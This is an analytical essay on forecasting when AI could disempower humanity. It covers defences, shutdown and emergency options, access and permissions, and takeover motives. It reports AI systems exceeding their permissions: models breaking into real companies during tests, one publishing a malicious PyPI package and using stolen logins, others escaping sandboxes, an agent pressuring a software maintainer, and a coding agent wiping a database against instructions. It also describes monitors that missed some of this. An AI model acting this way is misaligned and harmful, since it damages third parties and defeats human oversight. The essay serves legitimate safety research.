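AI crosses the threshold when the margin reaches zero. Suppose the leading systems start 3 units short and their capability grows by 1 unit a year. If defences grow by 0.4 a year and access stays the same, the gap closes by 0.6 a year and the systems cross the threshold after 5 years. If access also grows by 0.2 a year, they cross after 3.75 years. If defences instead grow by 1.2 a year, they match the combined growth of capability and access, so the systems never cross.

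The table keeps capability growth at 1 and access growth at 0.2, and varies only the growth of defences.

| Growth of defences a year | Gap closes each year by | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 0 | Never |

Improving defences delays the crossing more when they are already close to keeping pace. Raising their growth from 0 to 0.4 adds 15 months, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.1 adds more than 22 years. A forecaster who thinks defences will nearly keep pace should therefore be very unsure of the date, because a small error about defences moves it by decades.

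Slowing AI down delays the crossing, just as speeding up defences does. If defences grow by 0.2 a year and capability growth falls from 1 to 0.5, the crossing moves from 3.75 years away to 10. Carlsmith calls deliberate slowing "capability restraint", and his basic case for it is that safety work takes time.

Faster progress lets AI become able to disempower humanity sooner and at a lower level of capability, because people have less time to build defences. If capability grows by 2 units a year instead of 1, it crosses the threshold after 20 months, having risen by 3.3 units. At the slower pace, it would have to rise by 3.75 units.

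The model leaves out a lot. It adds capability to access, but a brilliant system with no way of acting on the world might be no threat. It treats growth as steady, but defences can improve suddenly when a new law takes effect. It sets a sharp threshold, although an AI's chance of success would really rise gradually. It also uses a single number for defences, when an AI may need only one weak point. If an AI is 5 units short of winning by hacking and 1 unit short of winning by persuasion, better computer security won't change the date when it can first win.

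The model's margin also concerns only whether an AI could take over, whatever its aims. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith uses a similar picture, in which a developer's "capability frontier" has to stay inside its "safety range", the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely. His measure of capability already includes access. But developers can widen the safety range by giving AI better aims as well as by building defences, so an AI could be inside that range and still be able to take over.

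### Hardening the world

Some defences protect the things an AI would need to seize or attack. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests several that AI itself could help build. It might write software that people can mathematically prove is secure, watch for rogue AI activity, or detect attempts at manipulation. To defend against engineered diseases, it could help develop cheap rapid tests, better disease surveillance, faster vaccine production and far-ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. Carlsmith adds that if law-abiding AI systems are already competing throughout the economy, it will be harder for a rogue system to gain outsized money and influence.

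It is not obvious that any of these defences would hold against a superintelligence, but Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's study of extinction, and his colleague Chad Heitzenrater think some might. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, proposes building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as those of physics and information theory. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and change to codes that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. An intercepted message could then stand for any text of the same length, so intelligence alone cannot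 reveal which one Alice wrote.

AIvan could still try to persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to act together. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of five people, and the chances are independent, it will persuade all five about once in 3,000 attempts. An AI that tried this at 1,000 sites would have a 27 percent chance of succeeding at one or more, but it would fail at hundreds of others first, and somebody would very probably raise the alarm. However, the chances may not be independent, because a forged order that fools one official may fool all five.

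*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND work, considers this defence against persuasion the strongest of RAND's proposals and is much less convinced by the others. The computer worm Stuxnet has crossed an "air gap", the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, and people can get round cryptography by manipulating whoever holds the keys. The reply argues that we should not expect safeguards that human attackers can break to stop a superintelligence. It also doubts that anyone will do the work in time, since repeated security reviews take years and few decision-makers are worried. An AI might not need to defeat every defence, because it could kill 1 percent of humanity and frighten the rest into submission.

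Stuxnet showed that air gaps can fail, but they can still be useful. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that good safeguards would make an attacker slower and easier to detect, which is enough to reduce the margin. The objection about time is harder to answer, because replacing the control systems of a country's power stations takes years even if AI designs the replacements in an afternoon. Hardening will therefore probably lag furthest behind when AI is improving fastest.

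### Switching AI off

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. People can contain an AI by denying it enough of these. The paper sorts such measures by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next shut down clusters of computers or parts of the network. The most extreme shut down critical infrastructure, including power, across wide areas, and would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care and food and water supplies.

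The right kind of switch depends on whether the AI is resisting. When automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, but none of them is trying to escape control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These work automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an AI that is resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each kept in force until people have verified that the danger has gone. If people lifted these measures too soon, a dormant copy of the AI might start up again.

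An off switch protects people only if somebody would use it. Suppose a two-week power cut would stop a rogue AI. The power cut would kill 20 million people with today's reserves, but 20,000 if hospitals and food depots were well stocked. A government is far more likely to use the switch in the second case. This is one of Gruetzemacher's main arguments for investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power. The point is also relevant to which shutdowns count as feasible under Greenblatt's revised definition.

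Gruetzemacher thinks resilience could go further and remove the threshold for a decisive strategic advantage, by letting people regain control, though with extreme losses, in cases where they otherwise never could. This is optimistic, because hardware that runs only with human authorisation might stop one generation of AI from reaching the threshold, but a later generation might find a way round that restriction.

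### Emergency measures against an AI that has spread

If an AI has already copied itself around the world, closing particular data centres may not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures with potentially worldwide reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Damage to power supplies could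 hurt people more than the AI, and the explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the internet has few central points of failure. Stopping the routing of traffic would require controlling most of the world's largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, since American organisations run nine of the twelve groups of servers at its root, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would require disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any of these methods might slow the AI's spread, but none would destroy the AI, and people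 would have to hunt for its remaining copies without the internet.

The last option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would track down its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might be too limited to win if people kept it under tight control, but might itself go rogue if they gave it enough freedom to win. The hunter could, however, use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers.

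Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is strong evidence about that case, but weaker evidence about faster and more local responses. He deliberately left out measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and he expects that governments that had planned together beforehand would have other options. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes in which it still depends on computers that people can identify. The strength of a defence therefore depends partly on how soon people notice the escape.

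They may not react quickly even then. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior officials advising the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was responsible was key, because the international response depended on it. An AI could keep spreading while officials argued about whether a foreign state was behind the attack.

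Preparation for AI emergencies has begun. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025 and classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The guide is a reason to expect defences to change, though it does not show that the ability to respond has been tested.

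### When the defenders are AI systems

Carlsmith wants to keep the world too strong for any single agent, AI or human, to take over. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he imagines power spread among many people and AI systems, with defences that improve continually. People would then not have to be certain of any particular AI's aims.

Much of the world's strength may come to consist of AI, which is a problem for defence if the AIs rebel together. To extend the margin model, suppose ten companies each run one equally strong AI agent, and the defences that people can operate without those agents are worth 20 units. A single rogue agent would face these defences and the nine other agents, but if all ten rebelled together, they would face only the 20 units.

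| Strength of each agent | Margin of one rogue agent | Margin of all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28 | −10 |
| 2 | −36 | 0 |
| 3 | −44 | +10 |

As the agents improve, a single agent that rebels falls further behind the rest of the world, but the agents as a group overtake their human opponents. Keeping the world strong works well against one agent, even a very capable one, if its rivals are about as good. It does not protect people from all the agents acting together, which is why Carlsmith treats a coordination advantage as a separate danger.

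The protection against a lone agent can fail too. If one company's agent jumped to a strength of 50 while the others stayed at 3, it would have a margin of +3 against everyone else combined. The sums also hold only if a unit of defence cancels a unit of attack. If one agent can design a disease more easily than nine can stop it, having more defenders may not help much.

People can improve the last column by raising the human-run defences above 20 units. Besides verifiable tools and AI that is not an agent, Carlsmith mentions kinds of conflict in which defending is easier than attacking, and augmented humans, including detailed computer emulations of human brains. If such measures doubled the defences to 40 units, ten agents of strength 3 would be 10 units short instead of 10 ahead.

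A defence is safer if AI only builds it than if AI also operates it. If an AI designs a vaccine and people test and store it, the vaccine still works after the AI rebels. But an AI security agent that guards a power grid could change sides and take control of the grid. Using AI to build defences that people can check and run themselves would get much of the benefit with less of the risk. However, some attacks may be too fast for anything except another AI to stop, and an AI might sabotage what it builds in ways that the checks miss.

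In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve defences radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures enlarge the sweet spot, so AI that helps build them could extend the period in which people can use its help. He is unsure whether such a period will occur or last. He also concedes that a plan to race towards it and brake at the last moment deserves scepticism. AI systems in that period would be nearly capable of taking over, and perhaps only the countermeasures would prevent them.

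### Which defences a forecast assumes

A date for disempowerment-capable AI means little unless the forecaster says which defences it assumes. There are at least three possibilities, and in the margin model, with access growing at 0.2, they give very different answers:

- **Today's defences:** if defences stay exactly as they are, the crossing comes in 2.5 years.
- **Expected defences:** if they grow by the 0.4 a year that the forecaster thinks most likely, it comes in 3.75 years.
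- **A determined response:** if governments treat the matter as an emergency and defences grow by 1 a year, it comes in 15 years.

Three forecasters could give these dates and agree about everything, including how fast AI will improve.

Today's defences are the right assumption for deciding whether to release a model next week, but not for forecasting a date ten years away, because people will have changed their software, their laws and their dependence on AI by then. The most natural reading of "when will this happen?" assumes the defences we expect to exist by that date, but forecasters then have to predict politics as well as technology. Governments alarmed by the forecast may also build better defences, in which case the threshold may be crossed later than predicted, or never, even though the forecast was reasonable when it was made.

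People can use a forecast that assumes a determined response to see how much they could gain by acting, but the forecaster also has to state when the response starts. If governments in the example wait until AI is only 1 unit short of the threshold, they start after 2.5 years and AI crosses the threshold 5 years later. That gives them 7.5 years in total, half of what they would have had by starting at once.

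The main definitions differ on this question. The table includes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher adopts. It covers AI that operates outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| Definition | Defences that count | Would better cooperation between governments delay the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepotent AI | Everything a suddenly united humanity could do | No |
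| Decisive strategic advantage (unilateral) | The opposition the AI would meet, including other AI systems | Yes |
| Takeover-capable AI, Greenblatt's first version | The same, but with no rival AI | Yes |
| Takeover-capable AI, Greenblatt's revised version | Every feasible step by human-controlled institutions over a few months | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not specified | Yes, if it makes control cheaper to regain |
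| Self-sufficient AI | None, since everyone has died | No |

The definition of prepotence already assumes that people agree perfectly, so only new means of stopping AI would delay it, such as hardware that people can reliably switch off. Such means would also delay takeover capability, but so would a treaty that made governments willing to use the switches they already have. None of the definitions specifies whether a ten-year forecast should assume the defences people will probably have built by then or the best they could have built.

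## Opportunity through access, permissions and dependence

Access is separate from capability in the margin model because an AI may never get the chance to use what it can do. Suppose a company keeps a model on a computer with no network connection, where one employee types in chemistry questions and reads the answers. The model might be very good at hacking, but it can't reach any other computers, and it can only affect the outside world by persuading that employee to do something. If the company then connects the same model to its email, bank account and cloud servers, the model can send money and start up other computers, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Many of an AI's opportunities come from ordinary deployment decisions like this one.

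### One assistant's access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted steps that officials could take immediately to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities an AI would need to escape control, how strong each would have to be, or how they might combine, so limits on capability would rest on guesswork. But officials can already decide where people use AI and what it can access. Stix and colleagues' framework therefore covers an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions, and they illustrate all three with an assistant that manages someone's email.

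The deployment context is the combination of a task and the setting in which the AI does it. Answering email is low-stakes for someone who mostly receives newsletters and invitations, because a malfunction might lose them a subscription, but high-stakes if a leaked message could endanger somebody's life. Stix and colleagues also list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as settings that can be high-stakes, depending on the task. An AI that scans old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps aim its weapons.

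An AI's affordances are the resources and opportunities available to it for affecting the world. The proposed assistant would have access to the email system, the user's calendar and files, and the internet. Permissions are what the AI is authorised to do with its affordances, in this case read, send and delete email and download attachments. An AI can have either without the other. For example, it might be able to open a social media site but not be authorised to post there, or be authorised to post but unable to reach the site.

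Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions a task requires. An email assistant, for example, doesn't need internet access, since the user can supply the information it needs, and it doesn't need to delete anything, because archiving also clears an inbox. The remaining permissions can still be dangerous in combination. An assistant that can both open every file and send email could send a confidential document to anyone. The user could limit it to one folder, or approve each message before it goes out. The assistant might also reveal the contents of one email while answering another, which the user could prevent by letting it see only the current conversation. Most such restrictions, including this one, make the assistant less useful.

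### When only a trigger is missing

Stix and colleagues expect people to relax restrictions on AI because restrictions make it less useful. They think this will lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could acquire by itself, enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing.

The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a failure that doesn't involve the wrong goals. For example, users found that when they asked some GPT-2 and GPT-3 models about one very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

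People could create the state of vulnerability by misjudging a system, accepting risk for the sake of usefulness, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI could also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo's summary of the work, adds that both could happen together.

The argument that society will probably reach this state, and then lose control, runs roughly as follows:

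1. AI will keep becoming more capable, including at things that would help it escape control.
2. This will make it more profitable, and more valuable strategically, to use AI in high-stakes settings with broad access and permissions.
3. People will therefore loosen the restrictions until a state of vulnerability exists.
4. Nobody can guarantee that a trigger will never occur, because alignment is unsolved and even a system with the right goals can malfunction.
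5. Society should therefore expect to lose control eventually, unless safeguards hold off the danger indefinitely.

The claim that capabilities will keep growing is the easiest of these to accept. The claim that people will loosen restrictions also has some support, since they already give AI agents enough permission to do damage. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. But such accidents also give customers a reason to tighten permissions. Society sometimes resists strong commercial incentives for decades. For example, regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although automation does much of the flying and airlines would save money with one.

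Granting an AI little access might not prevent a state of vulnerability, however, because the definition includes AI that *could* acquire the access it lacks. A sufficiently capable system in a poorly secured building might put society in that state as soon as its developers finished training it, even if they had granted it almost no access.

The step from vulnerability to eventual loss of control is weaker. Stix and colleagues write that every deployment in such a state is "a roll of the dice". If the chance of disaster is 1 percent a year and never changes, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But if improving safeguards halve the yearly chance every year, the total stays below 2 percent however long people wait. The argument therefore depends on the risk not falling fast enough, which is plausible when each new model changes the danger, but not certain. Stix and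 colleagues also rely on the precautionary principle, arguing that because nobody could prove in advance that a world was safe, people should act as if it were unsafe. That is a sensible rule for planning, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

The argument is even weaker as a forecast of disempowerment. Apollo's "loss of control" includes disasters that people could eventually contain, as well as extinction. A pure malfunction might black out a continent, but an AI that took over would have to keep pursuing control while people tried to stop it, and a random fault is unlikely to make it do that. A takeover would almost certainly have to start with misalignment or with a person directing the AI to seize power.

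### Competition and reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise treats opportunity as separate from ability. An AI would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the chance. That chance depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is authorised to do. An AI with access to cloud computing could create new servers or copy its own weights onto them, whereas a customer-service chatbot would not have that opportunity. This account closely matches Apollo's framework but is not independent support for it, because Charlotte Stix helped write the report.

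Bengio and colleagues explain why caution might not last. A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face similar pressure if they consider AI economically and strategically important and think other countries are not slowing down. Companies that deploy AI may also be tempted to do less to limit its permissions or keep it away from critical systems when such safeguards are expensive or slow to develop. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose controls unilaterally.

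Access can also become hard to withdraw. Stix and colleagues review a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which organisations across the economy adopt an AI that prevents cyberattacks. The AI begins to treat human delays as a security risk and locks out administrators. Operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in backups and in the basic software of machines, so recovery is slow.

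The scenario is fictional, but its main element, dependence on AI, already exists. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them, and fixing it after deployment disrupts the services that use the model. People may also lose the skills they would need without AI. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it to help find them. That is a modest decline in a single task, but a country that had used AI in most of its hospitals for twenty years might have few doctors who had ever worked without it.

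People hesitate to switch off an AI they depend on, which weakens their control over it, whereas the AI's own dependence on people restrains it. People's dependence could make an AI takeover-capable under Greenblatt's revised definition even if the AI itself did not change, because a shutdown that would close every hospital is hardly a feasible intervention.

### Power rather than intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasise what AI can reach, but they are much more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people owe their power to their tools rather than their intelligence. Humans ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as humans today, but they could not move mountains or alter the climate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded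 thinking about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor instead use capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change its surroundings).

The strongest version of their position is that danger comes from power and that people decide how much power an AI gets. One copy of a model might answer homework questions while an identical copy runs a national power grid, and no test of the model alone could reveal which copy was dangerous. On this view, a threshold based only on capability would be misconceived, because an AI at any level of capability could be harmless or dangerous depending on how much power people gave it.

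This view also makes the problem easier to solve, because people would not need to know whether an AI's goals were good as long as they could limit what it did. Engineers already have many ways of limiting machines. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, formal verification and least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect directing and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

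Capability alone cannot define the threshold for disempowerment-capable AI, and most definitions already allow for this. The main disagreement is about whether people will keep deciding how much power AI has.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with early humans also suggests a reply to them. Intelligence helped people make tools or take them from one another. A sufficiently capable AI might likewise obtain access that nobody gave it, by breaking into computers, earning money or deceiving people, and its power would then depend partly on its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that humans took thousands of years to build up their power and had no stronger species guarding the tools, whereas an AI would have to take its tools from owners who could notice and object.

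Both sides may be right about different systems. A weak AI has almost no power except what people grant it, so good rules about permissions are enough. A much stronger one might be able to get most of what it needs on its own. The date of the threshold depends on when the stronger kind arrives.

### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which models gained access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents found in a search of 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

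In each case, a Claude model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

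Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and broke into that company's systems. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, and broke into outside systems.

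Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install software that did not exist, so it set out to publish a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, and that seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email service that didn't need one. Its program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get into the company's database.

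These incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor. People had left a path to the internet open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The models mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as poor passwords. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It found that the filters in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Better-managed access would therefore have been enough to prevent them, whatever the models' goals.

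The behaviour of Mythos 5 supports the reply. It had an internet connection, but it obtained an email address, a PyPI account and a security company's login details for itself. Nobody had authorised it to attack anyone outside the exercise. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

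OpenAI's disclosures are stronger evidence for the reply. On 21 July, it said that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated test environment, then entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before, according to KQED, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had also escaped a test environment. The think tank IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes from that earlier disclosure that previous models had given up at the same barrier this more capable model got past. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was normal and that the change was in the models' capability.

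One could still blame the people who built a barrier with a hole in it. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. IST found the same enabling conditions in all the incidents it compared: testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the models in real time, and there was some route to the internet. But human responsibility for these failures offers little reassurance if AI becomes able to find the remaining holes more easily than the people trying to close them.

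In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, but did not authorise everything they did with it. A Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Internet access gave the agent the opportunity, but the maintainer recognised the attempt and stopped it by refusing.

### From a break-in to a takeover

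The Claude incidents are much better evidence that people can be wrong about the limits on an AI's access than they are evidence about takeover. Claude was told in a prompt that it had no internet connection, but it did have one. One incident happened in January 2026, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until July. The first organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins either.

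A model's own account of its situation does not reliably limit what it will do. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned as if real systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and the behaviour reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it.

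These incidents fall far short of an AI takeover. In each of the four Claude incidents, Anthropic found a single model working on its assigned task, with no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue a wider goal. The OpenAI case differed in one respect, since OpenAI later said that its agents had collaborated in planning the break-in. A takeover would also require AI to keep its gains while people tried to take them back, and these models lost their access quickly once anyone responded. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious program, and Hugging Face detected and contained its intruder.

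The incidents also cannot show that the models were incapable of more. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to copy itself out of the test environment, so nobody learned whether it could have. A forecaster who rules out a takeover because a model has no internet connection is also predicting that the connection really is absent and that the model could not open one.

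## Motive, or why a capable AI might not try

An AI that could take over the world would still have to choose to. The obedient planner described earlier would almost certainly succeed if it tried, but it never does. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true of an AI for takeover to be its rational choice. He assumes the AI judges its chances of success fairly well. Here, an AI "values" an outcome if its planning favours that outcome, whether or not it has feelings about it.

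Some of his requirements concern planning. The AI has to be able to compare plans by their likely results, and those comparisons have to determine what it does. A chatbot can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by comparing their likely results. The AI must also carry out the plan it chose, which people often fail to do. And it has to consider a takeover plan, so it needs to know enough about the world to see a path to power.

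The AI must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to benefit from seizing a data centre.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents meet many of these requirements, at least weakly, and that developers will build more that do, because customers want AI that can carry out complicated plans. The time horizon is harder to judge. A company might want an AI to help it grow over the next five years, but few customers need one that cares about the next million years. An AI could still come to care that far ahead by accident, for example if training it to avoid harm taught it to prevent harm in the distant future.

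### The choice as an inequality

Even an AI that meets all these requirements might prefer not to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith compares the choice to that of an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. Five factors matter:

- **Satisfaction:** how good the best peaceful alternative is. The employee might like her job and salary.
- **Ambition:** how much better things would be after success. She might have great plans for the money, or none.
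- **Inhibition:** how much she dislikes what she would have to do on the way, such as stealing from colleagues.
- **Chance of success:** how likely she is to get away with it.
- **Aversion to failure:** how bad it would be to get caught.

Let *p* be an AI's chance of success, *S* the value it places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, *I* the cost of its inhibitions, and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. If the AI bears the cost of its inhibitions whether or not it succeeds, it tries when

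*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the inhibition cost is 0.05, the condition for trying becomes *p* > *B* + 0.05, where *p* is the AI's chance of success and *B* is the value it places on its peaceful alternative. An AI that values its peaceful alternative at 0.9 tries only if its chance of success exceeds 95 percent, while one that values it at 0.2 tries if its chance exceeds 25 percent. Ambition is the gap between the value of success and the value of the peaceful alternative, so the second AI is much more ambitious, though both value success equally.

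Both thresholds rise if the AIs are more averse to failure. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, the contented AI needs a chance of success above 97.5 percent, and the discontented one needs a chance above 62.5 percent. The decision also depends on how much each AI would gain. Suppose ten AIs with different aims could take over together and split the proceeds equally, so that success is worth 0.1 to each. The discontented AI would refuse to join even if success were certain, because it already has more than that. A group can therefore have a coordination advantage that none of its members has a reason to use.

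### Why capability and motive are not independent

The chance of success is one of the five factors, so an AI can become willing to attempt a takeover by becoming more capable, even if its aims don't change. Carlsmith compares this to how few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, though nearly everyone would cross the road to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

A forecaster might estimate a 20 percent probability that an AI would try, and multiply it by the AI's chance of success. That works at one level of capability and can go badly wrong at others. Suppose the forecaster has no idea how satisfied the AI will be and treats every value of *B* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With failure at 0 and inhibitions costing 0.05, the probabilities are:

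| Chance of success if it tries | It tries | It tries and succeeds | It tries and fails | Success forecast if willingness stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 19% |

Doubling an AI's chance of success from 25 to 50 percent makes a takeover four and a half times as likely, because the AI is also more willing to try. Failed attempts, which might warn people, are most likely when the chance of success is in the middle of the range. Anyone who multiplies probabilities along a chain of premises, like the six in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), therefore has to estimate the AI's willingness to try at the capability level the chain assumes.

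Greater capability can also make peace more attractive to an AI. A very capable AI might earn a fortune lawfully and spend it on whatever it wanted. If its chance of takeover rose from 30 to 70 percent while the value of its peaceful alternative rose from 0.2 to 0.7, it would prefer to attempt a takeover at the start but not at the end. But the value of the peaceful alternative depends on people letting the AI keep what it earns and use it for aims they may dislike.

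### When takeover is easy and when it is only possible

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, assumes an AI that could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many routes. Two of the five factors then no longer matter, because the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and if its inhibitions rule out one route, it can take another. An AI with a firm rule against lying, for example, might find a way to mislead people that it does not classify as a lie. Almost any ambition is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only task was to make at least one paperclip, and it took over the world to keep checking that it had succeeded.

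The paperclip example fails if attempting a takeover is slightly risky. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that its paperclip exists, and that ruling the world would make it almost completely sure. If the attempt has a 1 percent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, trying leaves it with only about a 99 percent chance of having a paperclip, so it does better not to try.

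In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the same assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always gain something from more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but does not show that the reason outweighs all the others, unless takeover is effectively "free". He thinks imperfect training might be enough to stop an AI from trying if it could take over only with difficulty or by a few routes. An aversion to hacking and deception could block most of those routes, even if the AI's other aims were odd.

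He does not conclude that such AI is safe. He thinks there is no clean argument that it would seek power, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He also admits that in his 2021 report he moved too quickly from saying that power is useful to expecting that AI would seek it.

### Will takeover become easy soon afterwards?

Some researchers expect little time to pass between AI that might take over and AI that could do so easily. Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2025) that AI of human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, because computers are much faster than brains, developers can enlarge an AI by adding chips, and AI can help improve itself. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the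 strongest.

Commenters on the essay objected that Go was unusual, and that AI took much longer to surpass people at chess and writing code. One commenter thought that three years of roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely, partly because superintelligence would arrive in a world already full of capable AI. A defender of the essay answered that nobody can predict that period with much confidence.

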